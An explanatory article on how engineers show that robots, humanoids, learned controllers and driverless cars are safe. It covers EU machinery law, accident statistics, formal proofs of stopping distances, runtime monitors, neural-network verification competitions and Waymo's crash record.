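ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation sets general safety requirements, and European standards supply most of the technical details.

Under the new rules, a machine that learns must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). This is the same approach as a speed limit on an arm, since the manufacturer doesn't have to predict what the machine will learn. If a safety function itself depends on machine learning and can change its own behaviour, the manufacturer can't rely on its own declaration and must have an independent body assess the function.

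The Regulation also covers products used outside factories. Heute's *Mähroboter* describes its effect on robotic lawnmowers, which must not injure people. The law doesn't require a camera or any other specific sensor, so the manufacturer decides how to prevent injuries. A mower that learns must never leave its working area.

In October 2026, manufacturers were still waiting for the European Commission to publish the first list of recognised standards under the Regulation. The consultancy IBF Solutions expected the list before the end of the year. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

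The rules for AI in machinery are less clear, because the EU amended its separate AI Act in July 2026. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The amendment gives the Commission until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) instead describes the requirements for machinery as postponed until 2 August 2028. On either account, a manufacturer could sell a forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking in 2027 before the detailed AI rules apply to it, although the Machinery Regulation would still apply.

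### Injuries on record

South Korea has unusually detailed records of robot accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined every reported accident there from 2009 to 2019 in which a robot-related task injured an operator, and traced each one to its causes. Of the 369 accidents, roughly 30 to 40 a year, 355 happened in manufacturing.

Manufacturing had 96% of the accidents but also 89% of the country's industrial robots. On these figures, the average robot in manufacturing was involved in about three times as many accidents as one elsewhere, though this ratio is uncertain because the other sectors had only 14 accidents. The figures also leave out unreported accidents and don't show how many hours people spent near the robots.

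Humanoid robots have hardly any safety record. Their makers told Mint that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one. This is weak evidence of safety, because the makers have an interest in the answer and few of the robots work close to people. For example, Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

Some recorded accidents happened during work that the limits on distance and contact were never meant to cover. ISO/TS 15066 defines the shared workspace as space that people and robots use at the same time "during production operation". A technician clearing a jam or replacing a motor may have to work inside the fence with some of the sensors switched off. The usual protection is to disconnect the power and lock the switch off, so that no instruction can move the robot. Somebody still has to support an arm that could drop under its own weight.

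## Can a robot's motion be proved safe before it moves?

Engineers can prove that a robot's motion is safe if they assume limits on how fast people move and how hard the robot brakes. The proof shows that, from every allowed starting state, no motion within those limits reaches a forbidden state, such as the robot driving into somebody. No algorithm can determine whether a forbidden state is reachable for every machine that combines a program with continuous motion, but engineers can design a particular robot's controller to make a proof possible.

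### What the theorem covers

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a series of such theorems for wheeled robots. Each theorem has this form:

```
F → [α] G
```

F describes the allowed starting states, and G is the condition that must hold, such as "the robot touches nobody while it moves". α is the controller's program and the equations of motion for the robot and everything around it. The square brackets mean that G is true after every possible run of α. A run can end at any moment, so the theorem covers the whole motion, not just its end. The theorem resembles the {P} C {Q} theorems about program code, except that α also includes the equations of motion.

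In each round of α, a person may choose any direction and any speed up to a maximum V. The robot may always brake, but it may accelerate or take a new curve only if its distance from the person passes a test. The theorem covers every combination of these choices, so it holds for any route planner as long as each of the planner's decisions passes the test.

The theorem prover KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, and people supplied the invariants. The proof uses symbols for the braking rate and the other limits, so engineers can substitute the values for their own robot.

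### Stopping before contact

Nobody can prove that a robot among people will never touch anyone, because the robot controls only its own movements. A robot standing still in a corner can't avoid a person who walks into it.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a property called passive safety, which means that while the robot is moving, it never touches a person. Any collision happens after the robot has stopped. This is weaker than proving that no collision occurs, which they prove for obstacles that never move.

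A passively safe robot might still stop directly in front of someone who is running and has no time to slow down. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave enough room for the other party to stop as well. If a person moving at 1.6 metres per second takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second per second, the robot has to leave another 1.44 metres. This guarantees only that the person can avoid a collision if they try to.

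Passive safety also doesn't rule out physical harm. A person who trips and falls against a stationary robot can be badly hurt, especially if the robot is holding a sharp tool.

### How much distance does the robot need?

A robot moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v<sup>2</sup>/(2b). At 1 metre per second, with braking of 2 metres per second per second, it stops in 0.5 seconds and travels 0.25 metres, the same distance as the arm braking before a stationary hand. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.8 metres in that time, so the robot would need a gap of 1.05 metres if it braked at once.

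The robot might not brake at once, because the controller issues a new command only every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, it has just issued a command to accelerate at 1 metre per second per second. The robot then reaches 1.1 metres per second before the next command, and takes 0.55 seconds to stop from that speed.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² | 0.105 m |
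| Robot's braking distance from 1.1 m/s | 1.1² / (2 × 2) | 0.3025 m |
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.55) | 1.04 m |
| Total | | 1.4475 m |

With A for the acceleration and ε for the longest time between decisions, the published test is:

```
distance > v²/(2b) + V × v/b + (A/b + 1) × (A × ε²/2 + ε × (v + V))
```

For these numbers, the three parts are 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3975 metres, which also add to 1.4475. The first two parts are the distance needed if the robot brakes at once, and the third covers the delay. The separation rule for factory robots has a similar structure, but here the robot may also speed up during the delay.

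The model treats the robot and the person as points, so engineers have to measure the distance between their outlines. To simplify the arithmetic, it measures distance along two perpendicular axes and uses the larger figure. A person standing diagonally from the robot may therefore have to be 2.05 metres away before the robot can accelerate, although 1.4475 metres would be enough.

### From a stopping distance to a proof

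Mitsch and colleagues use an invariant to prove that the test keeps working: while the robot is moving, the distance always exceeds v<sup>2</sup>/(2b) + V × v/b, the amount it needs if it brakes at once.

The invariant holds at the start because the robot is at rest, when the condition doesn't apply. If the robot brakes, its distance from the person shrinks by at most v + V metres per second, and the distance the invariant requires shrinks at exactly that rate, so the invariant stays true. If it accelerates, it has passed the test, so in our example the person is more than 1.4475 metres away. After 0.1 seconds the two have moved at most 0.265 metres closer, which leaves more than 1.1825 metres, as the invariant requires at the new speed of 1.1 metres per second. Braking is therefore still safe at the next decision, and the same argument applies to every later round.

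KeYmaera checked this formula, but not the examples printed with it. In one example, the robot and the obstacle each move at 1 metre per second, A and b are both 1, and the controller decides every 0.05 seconds. The paper gives a minimum distance of 0.61 metres, but its formula gives 1.70. The five distances in its table for moving obstacles are the same as those in its table for stationary ones, so the error looks like a copying mistake. An engineer who used the printed figure would leave only a little over a third of the distance the proof requires.

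The paper's examples of maximum speeds show how much a moving person slows the robot down. With the same A, b and delay, the robot may travel at 1.48 metres per second when the nearest stationary obstacle is 1.25 metres away, as in a corridor. If the obstacle can move at 1 metre per second, the limit drops to 0.77 metres per second. With only 0.25 metres of clearance, as in a doorway, the limit is 0.61 metres per second for a stationary obstacle and 0.12 for a moving one. Another robot, with a slower controller and faster obstacles, may not enter the doorway at all.

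A robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety theorems, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robot can reach a destination and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they have to assume that the obstacle keeps moving, because no controller can get a robot past an obstacle that blocks the way forever.

### Computing every position a person or robot can reach

A single distance is a poor description of a robot arm, because an elbow can hit someone while the gripper is far away. A controller can instead compute a reachable set, which contains every position that each part of the arm or the person could occupy during a short interval. The check has four steps:

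1. Measure where each part of the person's body is, and allow for the sensor's error and delay.
2. Enlarge each region by the distance that part could move at its maximum speed.
3. Compute the space that each link of the arm could sweep through in the same interval, including any deviation from its planned path.
4. Check whether the two regions overlap. If they don't, contact is impossible during the interval.

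Suppose a camera locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, its reading is 0.05 seconds old, and the interval being checked lasts 0.2 seconds. At 1.6 metres per second, the hand could move 0.4 metres in those 0.25 seconds, so it could be anywhere within 0.42 metres of its measured position. The check has to cover the whole interval, because the robot's arm could hit the hand between two moments when they are apart.

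The exact reachable set is usually impossible to compute, so the software uses simple shapes that are certain to contain it, commonly capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Like interval analysis of a program, this method is sound but can raise false alarms, which slow the robot unnecessarily.

Engineers can save time by doing part of the work in advance. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a planner that computes each joint's possible movements beforehand and combines them while the arm is working. The resulting region is again larger than the true one.

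### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Reachable sets grow quickly over time. Within 2 seconds a hand could be more than 3 metres from where it started, so a controller that checked long plans would reject nearly all of them. A controller can avoid this by checking one short step followed by a complete stop.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a controller of this type, the SARA shield, from the Technical University of Munich. On the team's test arm, it ran about 167 times a second. In each cycle, the shield combines the next step of the intended movement with a braking manoeuvre that would stop the arm along the same path, then checks the two together. If they pass, the arm carries out the step; otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre verified in the previous cycle.

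The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified stop can follow it. It therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available and doesn't have to work one out when time is short.

An earlier version of the shield treated any possible contact with a moving arm as unsafe. The SARA shield allows contact if the energy of the part that might hit the person is below a limit. The limit is much lower if the arm could trap the person. For a hand hit by a hard edge, the team uses 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move away. If the arm has an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, as in one of the team's tests, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 metres per second.

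The shield also uses reachable sets to rule out trapping. An arm cannot trap a hand against a table if the hand cannot reach the table, if the gap stays wider than the hand, or if every part of the link is moving away from the table. Otherwise, the shield applies the lower limit.

### Barrier functions and command filters

A barrier function gives a number h that measures how much safety margin remains. The robot is in a safe state while h is zero or more. The controller keeps it there by limiting how fast h may shrink:

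```
rate of change of h ≥ −α × h
```

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still, and h is the distance minus 0.5. If the person is 0.9 metres away, h is 0.4. With α set to 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. When h falls to 0.1, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at h = 0 the robot may not come any closer.

This rule allows many commands, so the controller can choose the permitted one closest to the planner's command. If the planner calls for 1 metre per second towards the person and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.8 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the planner calls for only 0.6 towards the person, the filter changes nothing. The filter finds the closest command by minimising the squared difference between the planned and permitted velocities. This is a small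 quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle.

The filter should come last, so that nothing alters a command after the check. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a robot blends an operator's command with one from its own software, and the filter acts on the blend.

α has to suit the robot's brakes. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to slow down at α times its current speed. With α at 2, a robot approaching at 1 metre per second has to brake at 2 metres per second per second, the most the robot in our example can do. With α at 4, it would have to brake twice as hard, and the filter would rely on commands the motors couldn't carry out. Engineers can solve this by including the stopping distance in h. If h is the distance minus (v<sup>2</sup>/(2b) + V × v/b),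 keeping h above zero is the same as maintaining the invariant in the proof for wheeled robots.

The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on a humanoid called TOCABI, which weighed 102 kilograms but was listed as 96 in the model its controller used. If a wheeled robot were heavier than its model by the same proportion, the same braking force would slow it at a rate of 1.88 instead of 2. The TOCABI team used a type of barrier function designed to tolerate such differences, and tested it while the robot balanced on one leg and while a person controlled it remotely.

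### Tests on real arms

The Munich team tested how much the SARA shield slows a robot arm. Six people each spent three minutes on each of five tasks, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws. The team recorded their movements while the arm stood still, then simulated how far an arm with a blunt tool would have got along its path under different safety methods. Without any protection, it would have completed 100% of the path.

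| Method | Average progress | Proved safe under the team's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, assuming every contact could trap someone | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

A slow, constant speed of 0.25 metres per second does not guarantee safety, because even a light robot arm can cut skin at that speed if it has a sharp edge.

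People might behave differently beside a moving arm, so the team also tested the shield on a real arm while a person did the tasks in its workspace. The arm made 93.7% of the progress of a simulated unprotected arm, compared with 55.9% for the older method, which stops the arm before any contact. The team measured lost progress and didn't count interventions, but it reports that the shielded arm slowed only slightly between its pick-up points, while the other arm often stopped completely.

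To test the contact limits, the team drove the arm into measuring devices instead of people. None of the 100 force measurements, which covered four tool shapes and five parts of the body, exceeded the limit. The arm then hit a pendulum 145 times, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the shield allowed. These tests support the calculation of the arm's energy, but they don't check whether people stay below 1.6 metres per second, which the proof assumes. The proof also assumes that nobody moves into the arm in a way that makes the impact harder, so the guarantee doesn't cover a worker who swings a hand into it.

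Factories have started to use this kind of analysis. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applied the SARA calculation to the movements of a robot already working on a production task, and found them consistent with the limits for hands, arms and chest. It didn't check the much lower limit for the face, because the robot works below 1.2 metres, under the height of most people's heads. But a worker who bends down to pick something up could bring their face into the robot's workspace.

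Other recent tests are much smaller and involve objects instead of people. In *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026), a robot verified each movement before carrying it out. In the two reported trials, it successfully took an object from a cluttered table and pressed a lift button, but one success per task is weak evidence of reliability. The check has to include the whole arm, because the finger can reach the lift button correctly while the elbow hits the wall.

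Safety filters for humanoids often depend on obstacle positions that the robot's own sensors don't provide. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares several recent filters. One gets the positions from a separate headset, and another needs a description of the surroundings in advance. The paper's own robot finds obstacles with a camera it carries. The operator also selects the object the robot is supposed to touch, such as a switch, so that the filter stops treating it as an obstacle and lets the robot's hand reach it.

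### Checking the assumptions while the robot moves

Mitsch and colleagues use ModelPlex to check that a real robot and the people around it behave as the model allows. ModelPlex uses another proof to derive a runtime monitor from the verified model. The monitor compares the latest sensor readings with those from the previous round and checks whether the change is allowed under the model.

Suppose the robot was moving at 1 metre per second and has been braking for 0.1 seconds. Its speed should now be 0.8 metres per second. If the sensor reads 0.9, and the difference is larger than the sensor's known error, the brakes are working at half the assumed rate. A person who has moved 0.25 metres in 0.1 seconds is travelling at 2.5 metres per second, above the limit of 1.6. In both cases the monitor starts a fail-safe action, usually a stop.

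*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes mistakes that a monitor catches in time from violations that come too late to undo. If the planner orders the robot to accelerate when the person is too close, the monitor can discard the order before it reaches the motors and brake instead, so the robot never leaves the states that the proof covers. But if the person is already running, or the wheels are already sliding, discarding an order can't undo that. Stopping is probably still the best response, though the original proof no longer guarantees that it will work.

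The monitor is also a program, and its formula uses exact real numbers, which computers round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes another tool, VeriPhy, which generates machine code from the verified model and proves that the safety guarantee carries over to the code. Without this step, a rounding error could cause the monitor to accept a distance slightly below the minimum. An error of a millionth of a metre hardly matters to a pedestrian, but engineers need to know that the error can't be larger.

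### A slippery floor

A monitor can detect weak brakes only when the robot uses them, and by then the person may be too close. The proof therefore has to allow in advance for the worst floor for braking. Mitsch and colleagues prove a version of the test in which the robot accelerates normally but may then brake at only a fraction of its usual rate.

If the brakes may work at only half strength, the distance in our example rises from 1.4475 to 2.63 metres. The robot now takes 1.1 seconds to stop, while the person keeps walking. If engineers used the shorter distance and the floor was slippery, the robot could still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when it hit the person.

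Measurement errors add less to the required distance. If the robot's measured position may be off by 5 centimetres, the distance grows by 5 centimetres. If its measured speed may be off by 0.1 metres per second, the calculation has to use 1.1 metres per second instead of 1, which adds about 15 centimetres.

### A person the sensors miss

The test protects only people whose positions the robot takes into account. If a shelf hides somebody, the monitor has no movement to compare with the limit, so it can't detect anything wrong.

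Mitsch and colleagues offer a limited guarantee for robots that can't see in every direction. The robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path. Suppose its camera covers 60 degrees and it is turning at 1 metre per second on a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres. Its path leaves the camera's original view after 0.31 metres, but it needs 0.41 metres to stop, so it has to choose a wider curve or a lower speed.

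Under this guarantee, anyone who approaches from outside the camera's view is responsible for avoiding the robot. That is reasonable for vehicles in marked lanes, where drivers can tell which way the others are facing, but less so in a hospital corridor, where a patient may be walking backwards with a drip stand. A more cautious controller would assume that a person is about to step out from the edge of its view at 1.6 metres per second. The robot in our example could then accelerate past a blind corner only if it was more than 1.4475 metres from the corner.

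The SARA shield depends on its sensors in the same way. In the laboratory, a motion-tracking system supplied the position of every part of the person's body. In a factory, a box might block a wall camera's view of a hand, and the hand could then be farther from its estimated position than the proof allows.

### When no safe action remains

A person who steps out from behind a door 0.5 metres away has already broken the invariant. Even if the robot braked at once, it would still be moving at nearly 0.6 metres per second when the two met. A barrier filter has the same problem. With h at 0.4, α at 2 and a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the filter only permits the robot to retreat at 0.8 metres per second or more. If a wall is behind the robot, the filter has no solution.

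Engineers have to decide beforehand what the robot does then. Wheeled machines usually brake as hard as possible. Limiting contact energy protects people better because it can keep injury unlikely even when contact is unavoidable, but only if the robot was already moving slowly enough.

A humanoid may be unable to stop safely even when nobody is near, because stopping mid-stride can make it fall. In principle, engineers could compute every state from which it can reach a stable stance without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that this is impractical for a machine with so many joints, and instead trains a monitor to estimate which states these are.

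*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) uses two such estimates together. When somebody presses the emergency stop, the robot tries to halt on its feet only if both estimates indicate that it can. Otherwise it makes its joints resist movement, which softens the fall. This is more sensible than trying the same stop in every position, but the estimates come from training and can't prove that the robot will stop safely from a position it has never been in.

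*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports 12 trials in which a humanoid robot lost contact with its safety controller. The team cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.8 to 2.1 metres in that time. The team has not yet measured how far the robot travels before it stops at different speeds, and nobody can calculate a safe distance for this robot without those measurements.

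## What can be shown about controllers that were learned rather than written?

Engineers can prove exact statements about small learned controllers. For large ones, such as the software that drives a car, most of the evidence comes from counting accidents over millions of miles.

Most learned controllers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or receive a high score.

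A controller network usually performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the halting problem is no obstacle to verifying it. Verification is difficult because the network's thousands or millions of weights were learned, and there is no explanation of what any of them is for. The people who verified the seL4 kernel, by contrast, knew why each routine was supposed to work and could turn that knowledge into invariants.

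### No exact definition of a person in an image

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Nobody has written an exact rule for which grids show a person, and training a network would be unnecessary if someone had. A verifier therefore has no specification for "a person is in the image".

Most verifiers prove a weaker property called robustness. An engineer picks an image that the network labels correctly, and the verifier tries to prove that small changes to the pixels never change the label. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes one such test in which every colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The two networks in that test label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and proof of robustness around one image is no evidence that a network will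 label other images correctly.

The changes can also be physically tiny. In another test, a network has to recognise objects in a room while the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers that distance in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

A third test replaces the camera with a second network, which takes a distance and four other numbers and generates a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verifier checks that the distance estimated from each picture is close to the one given. This specification is exact, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can produce, which may not include a lorry lying on its side.

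### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Suppose a robot has x metres of clear space in front of it, and this network sets its speed in metres per second:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
speed = a − b
```

The two neurons, a and b, both use the ReLU function, max(0, …), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The robot moves at x metres per second when it has less than 1 metre of space, and at 1 metre per second otherwise.

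An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. Interval analysis can be applied here too. Since x lies in [0, 2], so does a. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], b lies in [0, 1]. The lowest possible value of a − b is 0 − 1 and the highest is 2 − 0, so the analysis gives a speed in [−1, 2].

That proves a limit of 2 but not 1.5, although the real speed stays in [0, 1]. The subtraction ignores the fact that a can be 2 only when b is 1. Splitting the range of x helps, as it did for ordinary programs:

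| x | a | b | speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | 0 | [0.5, 1] |
| [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |

No row goes above 1.5, so the engineer has the proof.

Extra layers make the intervals wider. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, 2 × speed) − max(0, speed). This leaves any positive speed unchanged, so the real output is still in [0, 1]. But if the analysis starts from the first interval, [−1, 2], the two terms lie in [0, 4] and [0, 2], and the result lies in [−2, 4]. A second such layer gives [−4, 8]. After ten such layers, the analysis can prove only that the robot's speed is at most 2,048 metres per second.

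Better tools track how each neuron depends on x. When x is between 1 and 2, b is exactly x − 1, so the speed is x − (x − 1), which is 1. If a neuron might be zero or positive, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools now combine this method with splitting and run it on graphics processors.

### Why the worst cases take so long

Each ReLU neuron either outputs 0 or passes its input on. Once a verifier fixes which happens at each neuron, the network is a single linear formula and easy to check. But n neurons allow up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how quickly this growth makes it impractical for a solver to check them one by one.

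Verifying such networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. No known method can always quickly find a counterexample or rule one out, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

One set of problems in the 2025 competition shows where the difficulty comes from, because it turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means determining whether some choice of true and false for each letter satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network receives a number from 0 to 1 for each letter, with 1 for true. A neuron that computes max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other neurons detect any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1, using expressions such as x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is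 zero only at those two values. The network can then produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Unlike the halting problem, this problem has an algorithm that always finishes. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations of neuron states, so the algorithm is useful only if it can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

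### From collision warnings to image classifiers

An early success involved networks of that size in a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had built the prototype from 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and its lowest output selects the advice. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that puts off choosing between a neuron's two cases until it has to, and that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. In 2025, the competition's organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks.

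Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and similar numbers) to 138 million, in an image classifier called VGGNet-16. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main group, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which belong to the same family as language models, had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion, more than 200 times as many as even VGGNet-16.

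The organisers counted five incorrect or unsupported verdicts from the runner-up, NeuralSAT, and 55 from SobolBox, which samples points and was not designed to be sound. When they allowed for rounding errors of a millionth, NeuralSAT's total rose to 17. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently.

Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs. For now, users of most of these tools have to trust the verdict without a proof.

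### When the network steers something

A network's output can satisfy every limit and still cause a collision a few seconds later. To rule this out, a verifier has to analyze the network and the machine together. It bounds the network's command, computes every position the machine could then reach, feeds those positions back into the network, and repeats. Errors from each round carry over to the next.

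Sasaki and colleagues report the state of this work in 2026. Each of their 12 test systems has at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). In one test, a cruise controller has to respond when the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved in under four seconds that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds of driving.

Proving a spacecraft-docking controller safe remained an unsolved problem for another year. The controller looked safe in simulations, but the computed region of possible positions grew too large to be useful. One tool proved it safe after the range of starting speeds was halved.

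The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. For a small robot that has to drive around an obstacle, one team trained two networks of the same size, the first on single positions and the second on whole sets of positions. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The results also depend on how the verifier models everything outside the network. In a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, two tools proved that an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second would avoid a near-collision for ten seconds if the pilot responded with a middling acceleration. With the worst response the system allows, they found a near-collision. For a pendulum controller, three tools proved the specification and a fourth found a violation, because it modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Smith's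 argument about models therefore also applies to learned controllers.

### Three million hours without an injury

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can run it and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

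```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3%. The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot injures someone less than once per million hours, engineers need about three million hours without an injury. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years, and a thousand robots would take about four months. If one injury happens during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

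The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a thousand robots with the same software share the same mistakes. It also assumes that the hours resemble those the robot will face later. If the robots spend the four months in warehouses where nobody runs, the record contains almost no evidence about how they behave around someone running.

### Waymo's record

The driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes one of the most detailed records of this kind. According to its Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could account for part of the difference, but the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate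 is only about 0.03 per million miles.

Three areas had no serious crashes at all, so the 3/n rule applies directly.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction. The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta a fleet no safer than human drivers could quite easily have had the same clean record.

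Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways, and weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. This group includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so doing better than it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver in a new car. An insurance study with Swiss Re partly addresses this problem. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

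Other limits skew the comparison in both directions. Many human crashes never reach the police, and the serious-injury comparison doesn't correct for this, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. For crashes causing injuries of any severity, Waymo corrects for this with a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures don't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

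Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that the law requires and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The difference in serious injuries is too large for any of these limits to explain easily. However, the difference is an average, so it can't show whether a particular left turn will hurt someone, and it comes from a service in which the cars can request information from remote staff.

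### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software. If a new version behaves differently, the miles driven by the old one are no longer direct evidence about it, so strictly the sample size goes back to zero.

If an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent, or about 0.11 per million miles, there would still be a 90% chance of none in the first million miles. A new version with no serious crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles before its own record showed that it was safer than human drivers.

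Waymo answers that pooling versions is normal in vehicle-safety research and that it tests every new version before release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far. For judging the next release, the tests matter more, as does an argument that the change is small enough for miles driven by earlier versions to count as evidence.

A proof about a network no longer applies once the network's weights change, but a computer can rerun many of these proofs in seconds or minutes. A runtime monitor that checks commands from any planner needs no new proof when engineers retrain the network, as long as the monitor and the machine stay the same.

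### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof to much more capable AI systems. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are unacceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

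The strongest guarantee is a proof that a separate program can check. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier may instead give a sound upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. The system can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish what the network's actions would do.

The proof about wheeled robots already has this form. Its world model is the limits on people's speed and on braking, its specification is passive safety, and its verifier is KeYmaera. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same kind of assurance for systems whose actions have far more complicated consequences.

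### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs need complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no comparable rules. He adds that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss limits that practising engineers have known about for decades.

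Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection more specific in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. He thinks people who built only such tools would lose out to those who built general-purpose AI.

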